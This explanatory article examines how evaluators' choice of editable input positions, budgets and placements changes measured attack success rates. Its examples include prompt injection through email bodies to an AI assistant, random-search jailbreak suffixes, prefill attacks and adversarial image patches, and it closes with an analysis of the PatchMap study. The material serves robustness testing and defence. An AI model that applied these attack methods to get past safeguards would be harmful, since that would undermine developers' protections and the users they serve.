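# How the attacker's choice of editable input positions affects measured adversarial robustness

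## What does it mean for an input position to be editable or fixed?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working as intended when someone chooses its input to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by attacking the system themselves and counting how often they succeed. The count depends on both the model and which parts of the input the testers let themselves change. Real attackers rarely control everything a system reads. A loan applicant can reword the job description on the form but can't change the repayment history the bank holds, and the author of a web page doesn't decide what a visitor asks a chatbot about it.

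*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones. The typical predictive system is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a predefined list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A generative system, or generator, produces new content. The generator that matters most here is a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An AI email assistant works as a classifier when it files a message under "invoices" and as a generator when it drafts a reply.

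*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial input: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term only for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model had handled correctly. The broad definition suits email better, since an attacker can write a message from scratch, which leaves no original to compare it with.

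A classifier errs by giving a wrong label, but generative models can fail in more ways, including jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in material an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts on it. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools, such as one that sends email. Injections are possible because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. For example, an assistant has to read a stranger's email to summarise it, and it can treat a sentence in that email as an instruction.

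The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define it in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a judge counted as successful. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple text-matching rule. Counting rules vary even for classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers count an altered image as a success only if the model labelled the original correctly, while others don't require this.

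Every attack success rate (ASR) is measured under a threat model, the set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can edit, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues group these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The parts of the input the attacker can change fall under capabilities.

### What counts as a position

A position is a place in the input that can hold content. In images, the natural unit is the pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a greyscale picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel. Colour pictures have three numbers per pixel, so Carlini and Wagner counted a pixel as changed if any of the three changed. A position can also be a whole region, such as the patch of a road sign that a sticker would cover.

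In text, a position is either a token or a gap between tokens. Replacing a token keeps the text the same length, while inserting something into a gap makes the text longer and shifts every later word. In a table, the positions are the columns of a row, such as income, age and occupation. In a binary file, such as a program, they are bytes, and a careless edit can break the program. Carlini and colleagues give malware as a case where the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered file still does its damage and escapes detection.

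For agents, input positions are defined in larger units. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's environment as a collection of surfaces, which are kinds of place that can carry an injection, such as an email, a calendar entry or a README file in a software project. They locate a planted instruction by which surface it is on and whether it sits at the start, middle or end of that surface.

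The opening of the model's answer is also an input position, though most people would think of it as output. A language model picks each new token based on all the text so far, including the part of the answer it has already written. If somebody else writes the first few words of the answer, the model continues from them as if it had generated them. Text placed there is called a prefill, and anyone who can write one can edit that position.

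### Editable set, budget and placement

Descriptions of attacks often conflate three choices. The editable set is the positions that the attacker may change or write into. The budget limits how much the attacker may do there. The placement is where in the editable set the attacker puts the attack.

In symbols, write the original input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the attacked one as x′. If E is the editable set, then x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every position i outside E. The budget is a further condition, D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest distance allowed. The placement is the part of E that the attack occupies. (This notation covers replacement. For insertion, E lists the gaps that may receive new text, and the budget limits how much text.)

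The field's standard mathematics does not include E, the set of editable positions. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs, where loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. This definition limits D, the distance between the original and altered inputs, but not which positions may change, so every position is editable by default. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks on image classifiers, states this assumption explicitly. Its threat model lets the attacker change any input feature and limits only the total change. Carlini and colleagues note that the assumption more often goes unstated, and warn that different assumptions about what the attacker can access may significantly change the evaluation of a defence.

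The most common budgets for images use a family of distance measures called Lₚ norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single position. Carlini and Wagner explain that an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by no more than the limit. L₀ is the number of positions that changed, and *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that it does not limit the size of each change. L₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small even when many pixels change slightly.

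An editable set specifies which positions the attacker may change, whereas an L₀ budget limits only how many. They are easy to confuse because both restrict the attacker to a subset of the pixels. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, an L₀ budget of 50 lets the attacker change any 50 of the 10,000 positions and choose a different 50 for every image. An editable set of 50 pixels is fixed in advance, so the attacker can't search the whole image for the positions where the model is most vulnerable.

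A patch attack involves all three choices. An adversarial patch is a small visible region designed to make a vision model err. Suppose the budget allows a 20 by 20 pixel patch with any content on the same 100 by 100 pixel image. If the whole image is editable, the patch fits in 81 × 81 = 6,561 places. If the attacker can edit only the lower half, it fits in 31 × 81 = 2,511 places, and if the tester always puts it in the bottom left corner, there is only one. The patch's size and allowed content are the same in all three tests. The evaluation must also specify who searches the available places, and whether the reported ASR comes from one place, an average over places, or the best place the search found.

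An attacker's budget need not be a number. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of attackers, from one who may make only changes that no human could detect to one who may submit any input. One attacker between these extremes streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers also want the stream to get through, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a large added border as long as they can still watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the starting input comes from, since an attacker who chooses it has more freedom than one who must work with a given input.

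### What the attacker knows

What an attacker knows about the system is separate from which input positions the attacker can edit. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge and can typically only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box category for attackers with neither knowledge nor direct access, and it lists constraints such as budget and computing effort under separate headings. The threat models in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also separate what an attacker knows from what an attacker can alter.

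So an attacker with white-box access to a model may still be able to edit only part of its input. If the email assistant runs on a model that anyone can download, a stranger can study every parameter and practise on a private copy. But to attack somebody's actual inbox, the stranger can still only send an email, so downloading the model doesn't change which positions they can edit in the victim's system.

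Testers should also treat the attacker's knowledge and capabilities differently. For knowledge, the security field's settled convention is Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works because such secrets tend to leak. Carlini and colleagues recommend this assumption, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker can't extract, such as a cryptographic key. For capabilities, they recommend that the evaluator set reasonable limits, because an attacker without limits could simply corrupt the model's parameters and make any defence meaningless. The editable set therefore has no safe default, and evaluators have to judge who can write where in the particular system.

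### Three attackers, one email assistant

An outside sender is the most restricted attacker. The sender can't rewrite the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and doesn't decide what the user asks. Some fields of the email itself are also out of reach. *InjecAgent* (2024), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools, requires test cases to plant their instruction in a field that an attacker could realistically alter. Under its guidance, the "from" and "to" addresses are typically out of bounds, the subject line is editable but may be too short, and the body is the preferred choice. In the simplest version of the example, the sender controls only the body.

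An attacker who can edit the text of an input may not be able to choose where it appears. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it take an action that its user had not authorised. Participants wrote the subject and body of an email, while the organisers fixed the user's request for each level. At the first two levels, the organisers also fixed the hostile email's position, placing it second of two emails at one level and in the middle of ten at the next. At the other two levels, search software picked the ten most relevant emails and ranked them, so participants could affect the placement only indirectly, through what they wrote. The contest also shows that attackers can know about parts of a system they can't edit. Participants knew in general terms how the defences worked,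 but they could write only one email.

The assistant's user is a different kind of attacker, who wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The user can edit their own message, but the system prompt and other people's emails are fixed. If the user sends themselves an email, its body also becomes part of their editable set.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model controls the entire input. They can write the system prompt, the user's message, any emails the model reads, and the first words of the answer before the model begins. They can also retrain the model, which Vassilev and colleagues class as model control, but that changes the model rather than its input.

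| Part of the input | Outside sender | User | Person running a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | fixed | fixed | editable |
| User's message | fixed | editable | editable |
| Body of the sender's email | editable | fixed | editable |
| Address fields and other emails | fixed | fixed | editable |
| Opening of the model's answer | fixed | fixed | editable |

No row is editable in both the sender's column and the user's column. A test in which the attacker writes only email bodies therefore gives no direct evidence about what a user could do by typing into the chat window, and the reverse is also true. Published work on jailbreaks can fail to distinguish even the user from the person with a downloaded copy. For example, the general description in Chouldechova and colleagues covers both attacks that rewrite the request and attacks that alter the system's configuration, such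 as the system prompt. An ordinary user of the email assistant could attempt only attacks that rewrite the request.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an ASR estimates an underlying quantity, and that the threat model determines which one. Their threat model has three components: what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and the conditions, including constraints, under which the attacker works. The editable set is one of those constraints, so changing it changes what the ASR estimates, even when the model and the goals stay the same. They liken comparing ASRs from different threat models to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a comparison that adding patients would not make valid.

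The model in the email assistant therefore has at least three attack success rates, one for each column of the table, and more if budget and placement vary. A developer who publishes only one rate has chosen one attacker, and readers can't tell which unless the developer also states what that attacker was allowed to edit.

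## Why does the choice of positions change the success rate, and how should it be measured?

Some input positions affect a model's output more strongly than others. Restricting which positions the attacker can edit therefore changes little unless it removes a strong one, which can make a successful attack fail. This effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where it can be calculated exactly with simple arithmetic.

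### The arithmetic for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies the value at each position by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the total, or score, with a threshold. A spam filter might do this with four numerical features of a message and block any message that scores above the threshold. The margin m is how far a blocked message's score lies above the threshold, so the sender has to lower the score by more than m to get the message through.

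Suppose the sender may change each editable feature by at most ε, which is an L∞ budget. Changing feature i by ε moves the score by ε|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, and the sender can always pick the direction that lowers the score. The features contribute separately, so their effects add up. The attack succeeds exactly when

ε × Σ|wᵢ| > m,

where the sum runs over the positions in the editable set E.

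Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this derivation for an attacker who can edit the whole input. They noted that the sum grows with the number of positions even though no single change gets larger, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. In their test, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restricting which positions the attacker can edit removes terms from the sum.

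Say the weights are w = (4, 2, 1, 1), the margin is 2 and ε is 0.3.

| Editable positions | Sum of weights | Largest drop in score | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 2.4 | succeeds |
| First, second and third | 7 | 2.1 | succeeds |
| First, third and fourth | 6 | 1.8 | fails |
| First and second | 6 | 1.8 | fails |
| Second, third and fourth | 4 | 1.2 | fails |
| First only | 4 | 1.2 | fails |

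An attacker who can edit three of the four positions may succeed or fail depending on which three they are. Editing the first position alone helps the attacker as much as editing the other three combined. A reader who knows only that "the attacker could edit 75% of the features" therefore can't tell how strong the attacker was.

The same sum determines the ASR over a whole test set, because the ASR is the share of inputs whose margin is smaller than the largest drop. For ten blocked messages with margins of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on up to 2.5, the ASR against the same filter is 90% if all four features are editable, 70% if only the first two are, and 40% if only the last three are.

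The effect of losing a position also depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. Under an L₂ budget, the largest drop is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so positions with large weights dominate. Losing the third and fourth positions reduces an L∞ attacker's reach by a quarter (from 8 to 6), but an L₂ attacker's by only about 5% (from √22 to √20).

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to work. Their attack, which relies on that assumption, did fool those networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and contradicted it. Networks were markedly non-linear even very close to an input, and more so in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum is therefore only an illustration for a deep network,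 because a position's influence varies from input to input and can change as the attacker edits other positions.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much larger a change the attacker needs when they can move an input in only some directions. An image made of d numbers can change in d independent directions. Suppose the attacker can only add mixtures of k fixed patterns, which were chosen at random. These mixtures form a random subspace of dimension k. The paper shows that the smallest L₂ change that flips the label is then about √(d/k) times as large as for an unrestricted attacker.

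The square root can be derived from a linear classifier, where the most efficient attack moves the input along the weight vector w. The projection of w onto a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space has, on average, k/d of w's squared length, and so roughly √(k/d) of its length. An attacker restricted to that subspace therefore needs a change about √(d/k) times as large to cover the same margin.

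An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which Fawzi and colleagues note may still be imperceptible in a complex image. With a single random direction, the change must be √d times as large, or about 400 times for the photographs they used, and it is easy to see.

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the estimate holds with high probability and is tight once k reaches a few hundred. For other classifiers, their proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat. They checked the estimate on four trained image classifiers, averaging over 1,000 images for each and drawing a new subspace for every image. When the subspace had 1% of the input dimensions, the changes needed were on average 4% to 10% larger than estimated.

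*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) extends the pattern to other budgets, finding that success depends on ε × (k/d)^(1/q), where q is 2 for an L₂ budget and 1 for an L∞ budget. An attacker who can edit only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the budget under L₂ and a hundred times under L∞. The linear sum gives the same L∞ result if the weights are all about the same size.

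The random-subspace result doesn't cover an attacker who can edit only a particular set of pixels. In a random subspace every pixel can change, but only in fixed combinations with the others, so strong and weak positions average out. When only certain pixels are editable, the result depends on how strong those pixels are. With the weights (4, 2, 1, 1), the formula predicts that an attacker with two of the four dimensions needs a change 1.41 times as large as an attacker with all four. The true factor is 1.05 for the first and second positions and 3.32 for the third and fourth. The factor can therefore be far from the average in either direction, depending on which pixels the tester or attacker picks.

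The result is also limited because it gives the size of the smallest successful change, not an ASR. It assumes that values can change continuously, so it doesn't cover word swaps, and it doesn't apply to patch attacks that put no limit on the pixels inside the patch. Fawzi and colleagues tried one subspace that wasn't fully random, which they built from copies of three words at random sizes and places in an image. It had about 1/228 of the image's dimensions, and they still found an invisible change that flipped the label. They acknowledge that this departs from their theory, and one demonstration can't show how far the theory extends.

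### Why a larger editable set can produce a lower figure

If the budget stays the same, adding positions to the editable set can't lower the true worst-case attack success rate. Any attack that worked with the smaller set still works with the larger one, because the attacker can leave the new positions unchanged.

Testers rarely find the best attack, though. They run a search and count what it finds, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on the true one. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) says that for attacks on text classifiers, measured robustness should fall towards its true value as the search budget grows. But in its evaluation with a larger budget, random search levelled off while better methods kept finding new failures, especially in film reviews, which had many more possible edits.

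A larger editable set gives an attack more freedom but also more to search, so with a fixed number of tries it can make the attack less effective. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) therefore confines its search to a subspace. Its black-box attack on image classifiers estimates a good direction by adding random noise to the image and observing the output. A limited number of noise samples covers a small subspace more densely than the full space, so the restricted search found smaller successful changes with the same number of queries.

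*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports the same effect in language models. The attack appends a string of editable tokens to a harmful request and uses random search to find tokens that make the model more likely to open its answer with agreement. With the search fixed at 1,000 iterations on Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google, the ASR peaked when the string was about 25 tokens long and was lowest at 60.

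Andriushchenko and colleagues give two reasons why more tokens can lower the attack success rate (ASR). First, the search reached a lower probability of agreement, on average, when it had more tokens to work with. Second, very long strings often led the model to answer an unrelated request. The search counted this as progress because the answer opened with agreement, but the judge didn't count it as a jailbreak. The 60-token string had the lowest ASR but not the lowest probability of agreement, so the mismatch between what the search optimised and what the judge scored was probably part of the cause.

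An attacker with 60 tokens who may leave some out can also use every attack that succeeded with 25, so these results don't show that Gemma-7B was safer against the 60-token attacker. If the attacker must fill all 60 slots, the larger editable set doesn't strictly contain the smaller one, and the 25-token attacks may not all be available. When an evaluation reports a lower ASR for a larger editable set that does contain the smaller one, it makes sense to count the attacks found on the smaller set as successes for the larger one too.

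### Four attack success rates from the same tests

Once the editable set is chosen, the tester still has to decide where in it to put the attack. Suppose the tester tries the same attack on every input at each of several placements and records whether it succeeds each time. The tester can compute at least four different success rates from these results.

| Statistic | How to calculate it | Attacker it describes |
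|---|---|---|
| Fixed-position ASR | Share of inputs on which the attack succeeds at one placement that the tester set in advance | Has no choice of placement |
| Average-position ASR | Mean of the success rates over all placements, or the rate with placements drawn at random | Can't control or predict where the attack lands |
| Best-single-position ASR | Success rate of whichever one placement does best across all inputs | Finds a good placement in advance and uses it every time |
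| Any-position ASR | Share of inputs on which at least one placement succeeds | Can find the right placement for each input |

These can be far apart. Here are four inputs and four placements, A to D, with each input vulnerable at a different placement.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | success | – | – | – |
| Input 2 | – | success | – | – |
| Input 3 | – | – | success | – |
| Input 4 | – | – | – | success |

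The attack succeeds in 4 of 16 tests, so the average-position ASR is 25%. Each placement works on one of the four inputs, so the fixed-position ASR is 25% for every placement, and the best-single-position ASR is also 25%. But every input has a placement that works, so the any-position ASR is 100%. A developer could truthfully report that no placement succeeds more than 25% of the time, even though an attacker who can choose the placement for each input would succeed every time.

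If all four successes were in column B instead, the average would still be 25%, but the best-single-position ASR would be 100%. If they were all in the row for input 1, all four statistics would be 25%, because input 1 would be vulnerable at every position and the other three inputs at none. The average is the same in all three cases, but the original case calls for a defence that covers every position, the column B case for a repair at that position, and the input 1 case for investigating what is unusual about that input.

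The average ASR is never higher than the ASR of the best single placement, which is never higher than the any-position ASR. The fixed-position ASR can fall anywhere from the worst placement's to the best's, so a reader who sees only that figure needs to know why the tester chose that placement.

A linear classifier can't produce the pattern in the table. Its weights are the same for every input, so if the attacker can change any one of several groups of positions under the same L∞ budget, the best choice is always the group with the largest sum of weights. The best-single and any-position figures are then equal. A gap between them means that the vulnerable positions vary from input to input, or that chance affected the results.

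Published work already uses versions of these statistics under other names. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators who try several attacks count an input as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of reporting only the strongest attack. They call this strictly more useful, but note that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the per-input figure. For image patches, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) computes both the ASR at each location and the share of images for which the attack succeeds in at least one location. It also computes the share of images that a patch succeeds on at more than a given fraction of locations, which separates images with one weak spot from images that are weak almost everywhere.

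The any-position ASR assumes an attacker who can find the right placement for each inbox. An outsider who can send only one email and never sees the result cannot do this, so the best-single-position ASR is usually the better estimate of the risk from this attacker. Someone who can retry, or who can rehearse on a copy of the model with a good guess at the inbox's other contents, may be able to find the right placement.

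The any-position figure also depends on how many placements the tester tried, since each new one can add successes but can't remove any. A rate over four placements isn't comparable with a rate over 6,000. If the tester tried only some of the placements available to the attacker, the figure is a lower bound on the attacker's any-position success rate.

### Two placements are also two attempts

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same attack in the same place can fail once and succeed the next time. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) therefore recommends running each attack several times to measure its individual success rate. The randomness also complicates the any-position ASR, because an attacker who tries four placements gets four attempts and might have done equally well by trying one placement four times.

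Retries alone can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta, without any attack. They kept the wording and position of each request the same throughout. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. With 100 answers per request, a stricter automated judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%.

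Unequal numbers of attempts have also distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% ASR for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method was credited with a success if the best of 392 answers passed, while the second was judged on a single answer. When they tested Llama 2 7B Chat themselves, unmodified requests reached 83% with 50 answers sampled per request at a setting that made the output very random. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

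There is a simple limit on what retries can achieve. If one attempt succeeds at rate p, it fails at rate 1 − p, and two independent attempts both fail at rate (1 − p)². At least one of them succeeds at rate

1 − (1 − p)².

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 25%, this is 43.75% for two attempts and about 68% for four. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts.

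This formula assumes that every input is equally vulnerable. Differences between inputs can only lower the result. Let pᵢ be the success rate on input i, and let p now be the average over all inputs. The share of inputs on which both attempts fail is the average of (1 − pᵢ)². The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the overall success rate of two attempts is

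1 − (1 − p)² − Var(pᵢ).

Because a variance can't be negative, 1 − (1 − p)² is an upper limit on the success rate after two attempts. Suppose the attack succeeds half the time on half of the inputs and never on the rest. The average is still 25%, but a second attempt raises the total to only 37.5%, because retrying doesn't help on inputs where the attack never succeeds. If the attack always succeeds on a quarter of the inputs and never on the others, the total stays at 25% after a second attempt.

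Chouldechova and colleagues observed this when they varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Over most of the range, the success rate of a single answer stayed near 20%, but the success rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and a request with a small chance on each attempt is likely to succeed at least once in 49.

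The limit offers a quick check on a published any-position figure. If none of four placements succeeds more than 25% of the time, four independent attempts at one placement can reach 68% at most, so an any-position ASR well above 68% must come partly from changing the placement. A figure below 68% doesn't show whether changing the placement helped, because real retries usually gain less than the limit allows. The check doesn't apply to an attacker who studies each failure and adapts the next attempt, because those attempts aren't independent.

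### Giving both tests the same number of attempts

A direct control works better than the limit. If the any-position test uses four placements, the tester should also run the attack four times at one placement and count an input as broken if any run succeeds. The difference between the two rates is the effect of moving the attack. The repeated placement should be the best single one, since a weak placement would make moving look more useful than it is. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used this kind of control in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, giving their baseline without prefills the same 115 attempts per request as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend testing unmodified requests with the same number of answers as the attack gets.

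Trying an attack at several positions can succeed less often than retrying it at one. Suppose an attack on a certain input succeeds 80% of the time at position A and never at B, C or D. An any-position test that makes one attempt at each position succeeds 80% of the time, while four attempts at A succeed 99.8% of the time. So a model can have a serious weakness at one position even when searching over positions gains nothing over retries.

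Testers can get the rates for several numbers of attempts from one batch of runs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a formula for this. If s of M stored attempts on an input succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, a selection of four contains a success two-thirds of the time. Averaging over inputs gives the ASR for four attempts, with no need to assume that all inputs are equally vulnerable.

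Repeated attempts count as real retries only if the model's answers can vary. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*, the attack text never varied and the model ran at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness. The hundred attempts on each request differed only because of small side effects of how the computer batched them. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct answers divided by the number of attempts. If that ratio is close to zero, the control has had almost no real retries, and a placement search will look better than it should.

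If an image classifier always gives the same label to the same input, repeating a finished attack gives the same result. Any gap between the success rate at the best single placement and the any-position success rate then comes from the placement, provided the attack's content was the same everywhere. But in many attacks, the content comes from a search with a random starting point. If the tester runs a new search at each placement, the control needs the same number of new searches at one placement.

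Errors by the judge also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on about 8% of inputs after four attempts and about 64% after fifty. Giving both sides the same number of attempts removes much of this bias from the comparison, but it doesn't correct either side's success rate. Nguyen and colleagues advise validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection among many answers, and note that equal numbers of answers may still take different amounts of computation.

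### Confidence intervals

An ASR measured on a small sample of inputs is a very uncertain estimate. The any-position ASR of 100% in the four-input example has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 100%. With 50 requests, a common size for jailbreak tests, a measured ASR of 50% has an interval of roughly 37% to 63%.

More placements don't make up for too few inputs. A test of 200 inputs at 10 placements gives 2,000 results, but the ten results for one input tend to be similar. If the tester treats all 2,000 as independent, the confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) is too narrow. A bootstrap avoids this problem. The tester draws 200 inputs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all ten results for each input drawn, and recalculates the ASR. The spread of the ASR over many such draws gives the interval. Kimhi and colleagues report 95% intervals from 1,000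 draws.

Comparisons between placements tested on the same inputs should pair the results input by input, because the same two success rates can be strong or weak evidence of a difference. For example, an attack might succeed on 30 of 100 inputs at placement A and on 40 at placement B. If B's successes include all 30 of A's, then ten inputs succeed only at B and none only at A, a split that chance would produce about once in 500 tests. If the placements share only five successes, then 35 inputs succeed only at B and 25 only at A, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

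The best-single-position ASR has a further bias, because the tester picks the placement with the highest rate after seeing the results. Suppose four placements all have a true ASR of 25% and the tester tries each on 20 inputs. If the results at different placements are independent, the highest of the four measured rates will average about 35%. Choosing the placement on one set of inputs and measuring its ASR on another removes this bias.

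Intervals of this kind reflect only the variation that comes from the choice of inputs. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, and a search can produce a different result each time. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 requests without repeating the whole experiment, so they do not claim that their differences are statistically significant. They recommend reporting how much the result varies when the complete procedure is repeated.

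## How much does location matter for attacks on image classifiers?

The effect of location is easiest to isolate in image classifiers, because a finished patch fits anywhere in an image and retrying it in the same place gives the same result. Published estimates still range from almost no effect to an increase in attack success rate (ASR) from 5% to 98%. Most of this variation comes from how researchers made the patch and which success rate they reported.

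### PatchMap

Kimhi and colleagues ran the most exhaustive test of location and released the results as a dataset called PatchMap. They took ten patches that Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) had published in *ImageNet-Patch* and pasted them one at a time onto 224-by-224-pixel pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They moved each patch in two-pixel steps over a grid of up to 12,544 locations, at its original size of 50 by 50 pixels and then shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and counted only images that it had labelled correctly without a patch. Any wrong label counted as a success.

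They also compared three quick ways to choose a location. The first took the best of four preset offsets from the image's centre, and the second picked at random. The third put the patch where it covered the most object pixels, using a segmentation model that estimates whether each pixel belongs to an object or the background. None of them searched for a location by querying the attacked model.

These are the results for a patch designed to make models answer "plate":

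| Placement | 50 × 50 patch | 25 × 25 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Preset offsets | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Chosen by segmentation model | 46% | 21% |
| At least one location on the grid succeeds | 84% | 79% |

The same patch on the same model has an average-position ASR of 39% (the random row) and an any-position ASR of 84% (the last row). Testing only the preset offsets would have given 32%, below the average for random locations.

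Kimhi and colleagues define a heat map of the ASR at each location but don't report its highest value, so we can't tell whether an attacker who always uses the single best location would get close to 84% or stay close to 39%.

Which patch looks more dangerous depends on the statistic. At random locations, "Plate" succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 32% for a patch designed to produce "electric guitar". But the guitar patch succeeded at some location on 94% of images, compared with 84% for "Plate". So "Plate" is the greater threat unless the attacker can search for a location where the patch works.

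Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, helped only a little against the large "Plate" patch. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the patch's ASR was 31% at the preset offsets, 36% at random locations and 39% with the segmentation model. The 25 by 25 version had a lower ASR, 11% at random locations and 14% with the segmentation model. The paper prints this version's ASR at the preset offsets as 0.9, presumably a slip for 0.09. Kimhi and colleagues give no any-position ASR for this model, so its worst case is unknown.

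### How far to trust the PatchMap figures

Some of the paper's numbers are wrong or inconsistent. Kimhi and colleagues describe a 10 by 10 patch as covering about 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%. They also report that the segmentation model beat random placement by 8 percentage points on average across four ordinary networks, but their results for the large "Plate" patch give 6.5.

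The size of the experiment is also unclear. Testing 50,000 images with ten patches at three sizes and 12,544 locations would take about 19 billion predictions, or about 15 billion without the locations where the patch would stick out of the frame. The paper reports far fewer forward passes (runs of the model), giving the total as over 100 million, 110 million and over 150 million in different places. These numbers would fit if each forward pass handled a batch of 128 images. But Kimhi and colleagues also describe the release as containing about 100 million predictions, which is enough for only about 340 images with every patch and size. Even with so few images, the 84% would have a margin of error of only about four points, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result.

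What the 84% measures is less clear, because a patch can cause an error either by misleading the model with its pattern or by hiding the object. Kimhi and colleagues designed the segmentation rule to hide the object, since they expected that covering the most important pixels would hurt the classifier. The natural control is to slide a blank square of the same size over the same grid, but they report no such test. The blank square would probably change some labels too, since there are thousands of locations to try on each image.

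Pintor and colleagues compared their optimised patches with random patterns on 127 models and found the optimised patches more effective, so the pattern contributes something. But they placed each patch only once per image, at random within 68 pixels of the centre, so their comparison can't show how often a meaningless pattern would succeed in at least one position if it were tried across a full grid.

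Their results for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which PatchMap also used, suggest that the patch's intended effect can be very weak. The patches cut the model's accuracy from 53.5% to 38.5%, yet it gave the patch's target label for only 0.3% of images. Errors like these could come from the patch hiding the object or from a distracting pattern. PatchMap stores the predicted label at every location, so other researchers could count how many of its successes produced the target label.

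The results for the smallest patches also need a control. At 10 by 10 pixels, "Plate" still succeeded in at least one location on 69% of images, and the guitar patch on 71%. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with 20 by 20 patches, optimising the pattern and location for every image, and succeeded on about 80%. It is surprising that a shrunken patch with a quarter of the area, made for other models, came so close. One possible reason is that PatchMap tried every location on its grid, while the Sparse-RS attack had 10,000 queries per image and used only one in five to move the patch.

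### Why an earlier study found little effect

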